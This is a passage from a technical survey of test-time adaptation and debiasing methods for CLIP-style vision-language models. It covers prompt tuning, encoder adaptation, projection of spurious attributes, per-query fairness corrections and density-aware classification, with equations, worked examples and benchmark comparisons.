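$$t_c'=\alpha t_c+(1-\alpha)\bar t$$

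Before rescaling, this multiplies every class score by α and then adds the same amount, (1 − α)x·t̄, to each. For positive α, the ranking stays the same, so any direct effect on the label must come from rescaling. Gupta and colleagues did not test the two parts of BiPrompt separately. BiPrompt beats SEraser by about one point, and their figures for SEraser match those published earlier by Ma and colleagues, so I would not treat the difference as established.

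### Adapting both encoders to damaged images

Changing the prompt can't repair an image embedding that noise or blur has distorted. BATCLIP, from Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BATCLIP*, therefore updates the normalisation layers of both encoders, about 0.044% of CLIP's parameters. It labels a batch of images, averages the embeddings that received each label to get x̄_c, and takes one training step to reduce

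$$L=L_{\text{ent}}-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\bar x_c\cdot t_c-\sum_{c\ne c'}\big(1-\cos(\bar x_c,\bar x_{c'})\big)$$

The first term is the entropy of the predictions, the second pulls each class average towards its prompt, and the third pushes the averages of different classes apart.

BATCLIP raised accuracy from 24.5% to 30.7% on ImageNet-C and from 61.2% to 73.9% on CIFAR-10-C. The third term of the loss produced most of the gain on ImageNet-C, reaching 30.1% by itself. According to the supplement to *BATCLIP*, lowering entropy alone reduced accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 11.2% to 0.9%, while the full loss raised it to 19.3%.

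Updating the text encoder matters much less to BATCLIP than the method's name, short for "bimodal adaptation", suggests. With that encoder frozen, BATCLIP still reached 29.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Adapting to damaged images can also reduce accuracy on undamaged ones. On undamaged CIFAR-10 images, ViT-B/16 fell from 90.1% to an average of 87.2% after adaptation, and the smaller ViT-B/32 fell from 88.3% to 80.8%.

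### Controlling how much each modality counts

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, consider a different task, in which each test item has both an image and a text. Each gives its own class scores, h^v for the image and h^t for the text, and a small module combines them:

$$h=\alpha h^v+(1-\alpha)h^t$$

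Suppose the image scores, weighted by α, favour "crab" by 3, and the text scores, weighted by 1 − α, favour the correct label, "spider", by 2. "Crab" wins if α is above 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. At α = 0.5, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to raise α, but "spider" wins only if α falls below 0.4.

MG-MTTA freezes both encoders and trains only the module that sets α, the weighting between the two modalities. For each modality, it sorts the class probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them with a running average from confident predictions. The preferred weighting gives less weight to the modality that departs further from its average, especially when the two disagree about the classes. Training balances matching this weighting against lowering entropy, and another term keeps all predictions from collecting on a few classes.

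Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.0% to 66.5% when the texts had changed, and from 21.7% to 26.3% when both texts and images had. However, the reliability measure can rate a modality as reliable when it is consistently wrong, because sorting removes the class names and makes 83% for "crab" look the same as 83% for "spider". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the running average can inherit errors.

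### Independent tests under equal conditions

*The Illusion of Progress?* compared 15 methods in 2025, using the same model, prompts and altered views. On ten datasets with a ResNet version of CLIP, TPT raised accuracy from 55.8% to 57.8%, and none of the six later single-image methods in that comparison did better. On four ImageNet variants, the best of them beat TPT by only 0.4 points. With SigLIP, ZERO raised accuracy on the ImageNet variants from 67.3% to 72.4% but lowered it on the ten other datasets from 73.9% to 71.4%.

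Huang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers more kinds of change. These are their averages for ViT-B/16:

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet variants | Ten other datasets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPT | Prompt vectors | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | Class embeddings | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| ZERO | Nothing, votes over views | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
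| OnZeta | Stored statistics | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| BATCLIP | Both encoders | 57.5% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| DeYO | Image encoder | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

BATCLIP does improve results on damaged images, but DeYO scores four points higher without changing the text encoder. Neither helps much with the other kinds of change. TPT does improve results on the ImageNet variants, by 2.7 points, but has almost no effect on damaged images. OnZeta's lead on the ten other datasets supports using information from earlier images, though that lead depends partly on estimating how common each class is.

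Neither benchmark tested D2TPT, SEraser, BiPrompt or MG-MTTA, so the evidence for those four comes only from the researchers who proposed them.

### Cost and errors that accumulate

In Huang and colleagues' tests, TPT took 0.35 seconds per image and BATCLIP took 0.57, while most methods without training took 0.10 to 0.15. A version of TPT that creates its views with an image generator took 21 seconds. Peak memory use was 3.8 GiB for TPT and 8.5 GiB for BATCLIP, compared with 0.75 GiB for CLIP alone. Speed depends heavily on the setup. Maharana and colleagues report 0.2 seconds for a batch of 64 images. On the same hardware, D2TPT processes 5.7 images per second and TPT processes 6.4.

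Restoring the prompt after every image keeps a mistake on one image from affecting the next. When Huang and colleagues kept TPT's changes from image to image, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Each wrong update made further wrong updates more likely, and resetting less often made the decline worse. Maharana and colleagues avoided some of this risk by resetting BATCLIP before each new type of damage, as in the SubTTA tests.

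Methods that store past examples can also lose accuracy, even if they don't change any weights. *The Illusion of Progress?* mixed deliberately manipulated images into the stream and measured accuracy on the normal ones. Five of eight methods lost more than one point on average. In the worst case, the accuracy of a method that builds a classifier from stored embeddings fell from 35.8% to 14.8% on satellite photographs, below the 23.1% CLIP scored without adaptation.

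## Projecting out an attribute described in words

A user who already knows which attribute misleads CLIP can describe it in a prompt, such as "a photo with a water background", instead of estimating it from test images. Chuang and colleagues embed such prompts and remove their directions from the class prompt embeddings, which needs no images or training.

### Deriving the projection

Let the columns of a matrix A be the embeddings of the prompts that name the attribute. The part of a class prompt z that these columns can reproduce is Aw, where the weights w minimise ‖z − Aw‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAw = Aᵀz, so w = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz. Subtracting Aw from z leaves Pz, with

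$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

The result is orthogonal to the embedding of every attribute prompt. With one prompt, this is the single-direction projection described earlier. The inverse matters when there are several prompts with overlapping embeddings. For example, "land background" and "water background" have similar embeddings, so subtracting the projection onto each one separately would remove their common part twice.

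Only the class prompts need to be projected. P is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so (Px)·(Pz) = x·(Pz). Projecting the images as well therefore leaves every score unchanged, apart from any rescaling.

In a two-dimensional example, the first axis is bird shape and the second is background, with positive values for waterbirds and water. The waterbird prompt is (0.8, 0.6), the landbird prompt is (−0.8, −0.6), and a picture of a waterbird on land is (0.5, −0.87). The picture scores 0.40 − 0.52 = −0.12 with "waterbird" and 0.12 with "landbird", so it is mislabeled as a landbird. Projecting out the background axis changes the prompts to (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). The scores become 0.40 and −0.40, and the picture is correctly labeled as a waterbird.

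Now suppose the phrase "water background" is also associated with waterbirds, so that the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projection turns the waterbird prompt into (0.224, −0.168), which is (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling to length one. Water then counts against "waterbird" as strongly as it used to count for it. An image of a waterbird on water, at (0.5, 0.87), scored 0.92 with "waterbird" before the projection. Afterwards it scores −0.12, and CLIP would classify it as a landbird.

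### Calibration with pairs of prompts

To make the estimate more reliable, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Let P₀ be the projection above, n the number of pairs, and d_s the difference between the two embeddings in pair s. They look for the matrix P that minimises

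$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\lVert Pd_s\rVert^2$$

This has an exact solution:

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}d_sd_s^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks components along the directions in which the pairs differ. For a single pair whose members are a distance δ apart, it multiplies the component along their difference by 1/(1 + λδ²). At λ = 1,000, the value used for classification, 0.4% of that component remains when δ = 0.5 and 9% remains when δ = 0.1.

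Calibration can remove traces of the attribute that P₀ missed, but it can't restore anything that P₀ wrongly removed, because P₀ still acts last. In the two-axis example with the bad direction, the waterbird prompt still ends up as a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), no matter how good the pairs are. Calibration without P₀ would give almost exactly (0.8, 0). On real data, though, leaving out P₀ worked well only on CelebA. On Waterbirds it made results worse, perhaps because backgrounds are harder than gender to describe in a few prompts.

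These are the results for ViT-L/14:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Projection | 61.4% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |

Projection alone slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With a smaller CLIP model, ResNet-50, projection lowered it much more, from 75.9% to 61.4%, while calibration raised it to 82.2%.

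The 61.4% for Waterbirds may be a copying error, because the same worst-group accuracy, average and gap appear in the results for ResNet-50 on CelebA. A later comparison lists 45.3% for projection on Waterbirds, which would mean no gain. Calibration has stronger support because it improved worst-group accuracy on both datasets with both models.

### Asking a language model for the attributes

RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, asks a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. For Waterbirds, the answer might be "water background" and "land background". RoboShot subtracts one embedding from the other to get a harmful direction v, which cancels whatever the two phrases share. It also asks for the true differences, such as a long or short beak, to get a helpful direction u. It projects v out of each image embedding and then, with u scaled to length one, amplifies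 the part along u:

$$x\to x+(x\cdot u)\,u$$

If u is exactly right, the second step doubles the helpful part of the embedding. Under the assumptions of Adila and colleagues, noise reduces the expected multiplier to no less than

$$1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+(k-1)\sigma^2}$$

where γ is the strength of the right concept in u and σ is the typical strength of each of the other k − 1 concepts. When the noise is as strong as the signal overall, the helpful part still grows by half.

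On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 45.2% but lowered its average accuracy from 88.7% to 79.9%. Worst-group accuracy reached 35.8% when RoboShot only removed harmful directions and 29.8% when it only added helpful ones. On CelebA, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 82.6% and also raised the average. Its worst-group baseline on Waterbirds is 18 points below the one Chuang and colleagues report for the same model, probably because the class prompts differ. RoboShot's corrected worst-group accuracy is therefore about the same as their uncorrected baseline.

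The method can also lower accuracy. With ALIGN, another image-text model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.3% to 41.0%, and average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, barely better than guessing. Results also depend on the quality of the language model that writes the descriptions. In a comparison of language models, ChatGPT's descriptions improved the small ViT-B/32 on all four datasets, but the model's worst-group accuracy on PACS fell from 82.1% to 74.0% with descriptions from GPT-2 and to 71.9% with descriptions from LLaMA.

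### PRISM

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) has the language model describe whole scenes, such as each kind of bird in front of each background, and then trains a matrix on the text embeddings of these descriptions. The loss pulls together embeddings of scenes with the same class and different backgrounds, and pushes apart those with the same background and different classes until their similarity is below a margin of 0.6. The trained matrix is called a projection, but it need not be one in the strict sense.

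With ViT-L/14, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2% and average accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 84.0%. PRISM needs no images for training, but a user would need labelled images to tell which settings work best. Molahasani and colleagues report that a margin of 0.6 gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and they used different learning rates for the two datasets.

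A simpler version, PRISM-mini, applies the ordinary projection formula to the attributes the language model names. It reached 69.5% on Waterbirds. PRISM-mini projects both images and texts, which gives the same scores as projecting the texts alone, as the algebra above shows. So any advantage over Chuang and colleagues' projection must come from the choice of prompts or rescaling.

Molahasani and colleagues also tested whether CLIP has the same biases in text as in images by classifying written descriptions of scenes instead of photographs. For the two groups in which bird and background don't match, accuracy was 33.1% and 41.9% on the descriptions, but 87.6% and 38.3% on the photographs. Both kinds of input show a bias, but in the photographs it falls almost entirely on one group, so text is an imperfect guide to what needs correcting in images.

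PRISM's results also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o, 77.9% with o1, and 58.9% with a Llama model, the last well below uncorrected CLIP.

The task in *UrbanCars* is to tell city cars from country cars. It is a harder test because it has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, that can both mislead the model. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares descriptions from a language model with the true attributes. The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of class, background and object, for class prompts and for a linear classifier on the corrected embeddings.

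| Correction | Source of the attributes | Class prompts | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| PRISM | Language model | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| PRISM | True attributes | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini | True attributes | 9.7% | 21.0% |

With class prompts, naming the right attributes made a large difference to PRISM. But those prompts were a poor starting point, because uncorrected CLIP averaged only 50% accuracy with them, which is chance. Every correction lowered the linear classifier's performance. Its average accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.9% when PRISM was given the true attributes, which suggests that PRISM removed information about the cars along with the shortcuts.

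### How many directions an attribute occupies

All these methods assume that a few phrases can capture an attribute. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested how many directions it takes, using labelled photographs of faces from the FairFace dataset. Their method, SPD, trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains. They then trained a new classifier to see how much of the attribute was left:

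| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing one direction hardly makes a difference. Removing ten hides most of the attribute but can also make other attributes harder to predict. Removing ten race directions cut accuracy at predicting gender from 94.7% to 68.3%, and removing ten age directions cut accuracy at predicting race from 71.4% to 30.8%. Removing ten gender directions left race and age almost untouched.

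After the projection, SPD gives every image the same neutral value along the removed directions. It takes this value from the average of images whose attribute was hard for a classifier to predict. This step restored 0.3 to 1.3 points of accuracy in a test on photographs of people in 52 occupations.

Despite these results, a correction may not need to remove every trace of an attribute. With two class prompts, an attribute can affect the label only along the direction in which the prompts differ. Complete removal matters more for a search engine, where nobody knows the queries in advance.

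Even in search, a method can treat groups more equally without hiding the attribute. Zhao and colleagues compared SPD with SFID, an older method that replaces 100 of the 512 numbers in each embedding. After SFID, a classifier could still predict gender 94.0% of the time. But in image searches using gender-neutral captions, SFID reduced the skew in the results from 0.172 to 0.074, nearly as much as SPD, which reduced it to 0.070 with five directions removed. The two methods also performed similarly on the occupation photographs. On CounterAnimal, Zaigrajew and colleagues similarly found that removing the directions that separated a concept perfectly did not improve classification the most.

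### Bias that varies between groups of images

A single correction may also fail if the bias differs between kinds of picture. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured how evenly 29 CLIP models matched pictures of different people with their captions. They clustered the pictures in each model's embedding space, then kept five groups that the models' clusters agreed on: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking and guitars.

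The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole dataset had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Across the 29 models, gender bias on watermarked pictures had a rank correlation of 0.59 with overall gender bias. For the other four groups of pictures, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant.

Some of this variation may be noise, since a group could contain as few as 100 images. The study measured differences in retrieval accuracy rather than the direction in which each group's embeddings encode gender, so the variation is only indirect evidence that each group needs its own projection. It is still a good reason not to judge a model by one overall figure.

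### BendVLM

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate correction for each search query. For "a picture of a nurse", a language model writes versions with "male nurse" and "female nurse". The method subtracts the original query's embedding from each version's embedding to get a set of directions, and adds the embeddings of general prompts such as "a picture of a man" to that set. It then projects the query's embedding away from all these directions.

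This doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of relevant pictures of men and of women, the projected query z still favours one group unless z·(μ₁ − μ₂) is zero. BendVLM therefore takes a reference set of images labelled by gender, finds the 100 of each gender that are most similar to the query, and averages each hundred to estimate μ₁ and μ₂. It then moves the query as little as possible to make it equally similar to both averages. For two groups, the published solution simplifies to

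$$z^*\propto z-\frac{z\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

This is another projection, but its direction comes from images near the query and not from words.

Gerych and colleagues measured bias with MaxSkew, the logarithm of the largest ratio between a group's share of the search results and its share of the collection. A value of 0 means that the two shares match for every group, and 0.30 means that the most overrepresented group's share of the results is 1.35 times its share of the collection. They searched FairFace for negative words such as "delinquent" and CelebA for hair colours. For hair colour, they also measured AUC, the probability that a picture with the right colour scores higher than one without it. The table shows the AUC for the gender with the lower AUC.

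| Method | FairFace, gender MaxSkew (ViT-B/16) | FairFace, gender MaxSkew (ViT-L/14) | CelebA, gender MaxSkew (ViT-L/14) | CelebA, worst-group AUC (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.761 |
| Projection | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.295 | 0.807 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.260 | 0.803 |
| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.802 |

On FairFace, one fixed projection roughly halved gender bias in the larger model but increased it in the smaller one, while BendVLM reduced it in both. On CelebA, most of BendVLM's gain in AUC came from the words, and most of its gain in fairness came from the reference images. Using only the words gave an AUC of 0.796 and a MaxSkew of 0.308, while using only the images gave 0.754 and 0.204. Reference images from FairFace also worked for searches on CelebA, with an AUC of 0.791 and a MaxSkew of 0.116.

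MaxSkew is a questionable target for hair colour. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a perfect search for blond hair would return mostly women and score badly. Proportional results are a more sensible goal for words like "delinquent", which don't describe a person's appearance.

Correcting for gender can also increase racial bias. When Gerych and colleagues corrected hair-colour searches on FairFace for gender, their two measures of racial skew rose by 38% and 25%. Neither rose when they used only the reference images, so the increase seems to come from projecting out the words.

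### Reward gating

Many searches have nothing to do with people, and correcting them for gender can only do harm. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, published in July, first decide whether a query needs correcting. Their method finds the best match y* for the query q and compares its similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set A of attribute prompts. It turns the correction on if

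$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

Suppose the image that best matches "a doctor" scores 0.27 with the query and 0.26 on average with the gender prompts. The difference is 0.01, so the correction applies. A picture of a toaster might score 0.30 with "a toaster" and 0.15 with the gender prompts, a difference of 0.15, so the correction does not apply.

The next step is a short round of training rather than a projection. For each query, the method updates the encoder that processes it, then restores the old weights. The reward favours candidates that a fixed CLIP model scores as a good match. If the correction is on, the method also estimates the gender shown in each candidate and penalises the overrepresented gender. If 70% of the candidates show men, a picture that clearly shows a man gets a penalty proportional to 0.2, and one that clearly shows a woman gets an equal bonus.

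With ViT-B/16, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.114 to 0.051 on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, and from 0.478 to 0.053 on the occupation photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, while Chuang and colleagues' method lowered it to 65.1%. Most of the rise came from using the larger ViT-L/14 as the reward model. With a reward model the same size as the model being corrected, accuracy was 68.7% and MaxSkew was still 0.050.

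Han and colleagues' best evidence for the selective approach is a test on age. Correcting every query reduced MaxSkew to 0.149 but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%. Correcting only the selected queries gave nearly the same MaxSkew, 0.151, and an accuracy of 70.4%. But on the occupation photographs, age MaxSkew barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742.

The gate turned on for at least 99.8% of queries on the two datasets of people and for 0.1% of those on ImageNet. This test is easy because telling photographs of people from photographs of objects is much simpler than judging which searches for people need correcting. In the failures that Han and colleagues show, a prominent object or scene kept the gate off. The method is also slow, taking 111 milliseconds per query with the correction off and 467 with it on, compared with 4.5 for ordinary CLIP. Han and colleagues did not compare it with BendVLM.

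### Projection in models that generate images or text

Some image generators take CLIP's text embeddings as input, so correcting a prompt's embedding can change the images. Chuang and colleagues calibrated a matrix on 80 professions and applied it to prompts for 20 others in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They left out the initial projection because they wanted to balance gender rather than erase it. According to human raters, the average share of the more common gender fell from 83% to 76%. The same approach with pairs of backgrounds produced waterbirds on both land and water, while the original model had shown them only on water.

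A correction to CLIP may not carry over to models that are trained further. Ramos and colleagues trained captioning and question-answering models on top of their 29 CLIP models. In 28 comparisons, they found no consistent relationship between the bias of a CLIP model and the bias of the model built on it. They suggest that training the models to work with the same language model makes their internal representations more alike.

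In models that write about pictures, projection can instead act on the image embeddings inside the trained model. Saini, Tang and colleagues argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* (May 2026) that fitting images into a language model's embedding space also makes their embeddings pick up patterns from language. A model may then mention a cup when describing a picture of a dining table without one, because captions about dining tables often mention cups.

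They embedded captions, calculated the mean m, and found the directions k₁, k₂ and so on in which the caption embeddings vary most. They then replace each image embedding v with

$$v-\sum_i\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

This gives every image the captions' average value along the chosen directions, much as SPD gives every face a neutral value. The directions come from the captions, so no one has to describe the bias in words.

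With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, and the captions still mentioned about 67% of the objects that were present. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of present objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present rose by about one point for both models. The best competing methods came within 0.2 points of that accuracy, but most of them change how the model generates text, while the projection adds no measurable computation.

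Saini and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise 80 kinds of object from the image embeddings inside the language model. In every layer, the classifiers did better after the projection, so the removed directions had been obscuring visual detail. It is less certain that those directions carry linguistic habits specifically, because removing any large component unrelated to the objects could have a similar effect.

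## Correcting each image separately

A corrected set of class prompts is the same for every image, whatever its background. Newer methods instead adjust each image's embedding, scores or pixels by an amount that depends on the image.

### What a text correction leaves behind

Projecting out the phrase "water background" can leave part of the shortcut, because the phrase only approximates how real water changes an image embedding. Suppose the first axis is the direction of the phrase, and water adds (0.4, 0.3) to an image embedding. If the "waterbird" prompt exceeds the "landbird" prompt by 0.1 on both axes, water raises the "waterbird" score by 0.07 relative to the "landbird" score. Projection removes the first axis, which reduces this increase to 0.03.

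A text correction can make the bias worse. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) tested one such correction, calibrated projection, on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. With a medical version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.2% to 21.4%, while average accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.5%.

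PerceptionCLIP (2024) guesses each image's background and names it in the class prompts. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* that this blocks the shortcut only if the description is accurate, and that a wrong description can add a new bias. In their tests on Waterbirds, finer descriptions raised PerceptionCLIP's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 75.1% with ViT-L/14, but lowered it from 57.3% to 46.1% with ViT-B/32.

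### TIE: a separate shift for each background

TIE, the method of Lu and colleagues, moves the image embedding away from the prompt that describes its background. Let v_a be the embedding of "a photo with a water background", scaled to length one. TIE averages x·v_a over images with that background to get λ_a, then replaces each of their embeddings with

$$x-\lambda_a v_a$$

If t_w and t_l are the embeddings of the waterbird and landbird prompts, this correction changes the waterbird score minus the landbird score by −λ_a v_a·(t_w − t_l), which is the same for every image over water. TIE therefore gives each background its own threshold between the classes, which no single pair of class prompts can do.

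Suppose "waterbird" leads "landbird" by an average of 0.05 for waterbirds over water and 0.01 for landbirds over water. On land, the average lead is −0.01 for waterbirds and −0.05 for landbirds. Landbirds over water and waterbirds on land then usually get the wrong label. Subtracting 0.03 from every lead over water and adding 0.03 to every lead on land changes the averages to 0.02 for waterbirds and −0.02 for landbirds on both backgrounds.

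The best shift follows from a simple model. For one background, let the leads of waterbirds and landbirds follow normal distributions with means m_w and m_l and the same standard deviation σ. If a correction adds s to every lead, the two groups' accuracies add up to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_w+s}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_l+s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the maximum, the two bell curves have the same height at zero, so m_w + s = −(m_l + s) and

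$$s=-\frac{m_w+m_l}{2}$$

In the model that Lu and colleagues analyse, subtracting the average background part from the image embedding shifts it so that accuracy is equal for the two groups. TIE estimates that background part from the text direction.

The formula gives both classes equal weight, but the method has no class labels, so λ_a is a plain average. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in x·v_a between the two kinds of bird (p = 0.78 and 0.40 for two CLIP models), though this doesn't show that there is none. They have better evidence from Waterbirds, where they tried a range of values for λ_a and the estimate was close to the value with the highest worst-group accuracy.

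RoboShot's projection removes each image's own component along v, while TIE subtracts the group's average component from every image in the group. Projection is better if v is exact, because it also removes differences in how strongly images show the background. If v also encodes some class information, TIE's constant shift does less harm because it preserves the differences between images in the group.

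In a small version of the model, the background and the class each add 1 or −1 to an image, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the class prompts weigh both equally. Worst-group accuracy is 50% without correction. With an exact background direction, projection raises it to 84% and TIE to 76%. With a direction that is two parts background to one part class, projection raises it to 67% and TIE to 71%. Lu and colleagues compared the methods using 36 pairs of background prompts, such as "forest" and "lake", and found that TIE depended less on the wording.

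### TIE* and wrong guesses

TIE requires the background label of every test image. TIE* predicts this label by comparing the image with the background prompts, as in ordinary zero-shot classification. A wrong prediction moves the image in the wrong direction. In the example above, a landbird over water starts with a lead of 0.01 for "waterbird". If TIE* misclassifies the water as land, it adds 0.03 to the lead instead of subtracting it, and the lead grows to 0.04.

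These errors substantially lower accuracy on Waterbirds. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 41.4% without correction, 61.2% with TIE* and 71.4% with TIE. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TIE raised it from 35.4% to 53.0%, but TIE* lowered it to 34.1%. Calibrated projection reached 64.8% on the same model. Lu and colleagues suspect that the ResNet-50 model's text and image directions for the background do not match well.

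Lu and colleagues closed much of the gap by training a small network to guess the background more accurately. With 1,000 labelled images, the results for ViT-B/32 nearly matched those of TIE. The results also depend on the words used to describe the background. With ViT-L/14, TIE* reached 65.3% using specific terms such as "lake" and "farmland", but 54.0% using "fluid" and "ground".

TIE also corrects only the attribute named in the prompts. In one picture of a bird with a prominent watermark, a prompt about water left the model's attention on the watermark, while a prompt about a watermark moved it to the bird.

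### Density-aware translation

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, compare the test image with example images from each group. The method, DAT, has four steps:

1. Choose the same number of reference images for each combination of class and background, 56 per group on Waterbirds. A greedy procedure picks images whose average stays close to the group's mean.
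2. Measure how unusual the test image is within each group g.
3. Calculate the image's similarity s_g to a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", and divide it by a power of that measure.
4. For each class, average its corrected group scores with the uncorrected score of the ordinary class prompt. The label is the class with the highest score among all these averages and the corrected group scores.

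The measure in the second step compares distances. Let r_k(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest reference image in the group, and N_k(x) the set of its k nearest. Then

$$D_g(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(o)},\qquad \tilde s_g=\frac{s_g}{D_g(x)^{\lambda}}$$

D_g is about 1 if the image is as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and larger if the image lies outside the group. Suppose a landbird over water scores 0.31 with "a waterbird in water" and 0.30 with "a landbird in water", and D_g is 1.05 for the first group and 1.00 for the second. At λ = 10, the value used for Waterbirds, the scores become 0.19 and 0.30, so the landbird group scores much higher. At λ = 1, the value used for CelebA, it scores higher by less than 0.005.

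With λ = 10, small differences in distance outweigh most differences in similarity to the prompts, so DAT behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier with labelled examples. DAT does not need the test image's background as an input. A variant, DAT*, predicts the backgrounds of the reference images but still uses their class labels to sort them into groups.

### Why cosine similarity misses the spread

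Cosine similarity measures how far an image lies from a prompt's direction but ignores which way it deviates. This matters if a group's embeddings form an oval cloud instead of a round one. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues model such a cloud with the Kent distribution, whose log density is

$$\log p(x)=\kappa\,\gamma_1\cdot x+\beta\left[(\gamma_2\cdot x)^2-(\gamma_3\cdot x)^2\right]-\text{constant}$$

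Here γ₁ points to the centre of the cloud, and for positive β the cloud is long along γ₂ and narrow along γ₃. Two images can be equally similar to γ₁ while one is displaced by r along γ₂ and the other by r along γ₃. A prompt along γ₁ gives them equal scores, but the first image's log density is higher by 2βr². With β = 20 and r = 0.2, images like the first are about five times as common in the group.

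The theorem for DAT assumes that D tracks this density:

$$\log D_g(x)=-a\log p_g(x)+b+\text{a bounded error}$$

with a > 0. Subtracting λ log D from a score then adds aλ log p, which includes the missing term. With equally common groups, the result agrees with the best possible classifier if the difference in density outweighs the difference in similarity and the errors.

The assumption is doubtful for D, which divides the image's distance by its neighbours' distances and is therefore close to 1 for typical members of both dense and sparse groups. A plain distance to the k-th neighbour would fit the theory better, but with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds it gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.1% to 71.5%, depending on k, compared with 75.1% for D. The theorem also subtracts λ log D from the similarity itself, whereas dividing the similarity by a power of D subtracts it from the logarithm of the similarity.

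The experimental support for DAT is stronger than the theoretical support. Assigning up to 15% of the reference images to the wrong group left ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy between 80.4% and 83.7%. However, some of the gain does not require local distances, since centring the embeddings and using the group prompts reached 66.5%, compared with 83.3% for DAT.

Guessing the attributes worked poorly on satellite photographs of 62 kinds of land use, grouped by world region. DAT raised accuracy in the worst region from 18.1% to 27.8%, but DAT*, which uses guessed attributes, reached only 18.6%. On chest X-rays, DAT* did better than DAT, with 72.4% against 65.2%. Those figures match 21 correct answers out of 29 and 15 out of 23, so a few X-rays could reverse the order.

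### SAGE: choosing the most decisive prompt

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, leave the embeddings alone and choose a prompt template for each image, without naming any attribute. SAGE tries 80 templates, such as "a sketch of a" and "a bright photo of a", followed by the class name. With t_c^j for the embedding of class c in template j, it picks the template with the largest spread of scores:

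$$\max_c x\cdot t_c^{\,j}-\min_c x\cdot t_c^{\,j}$$

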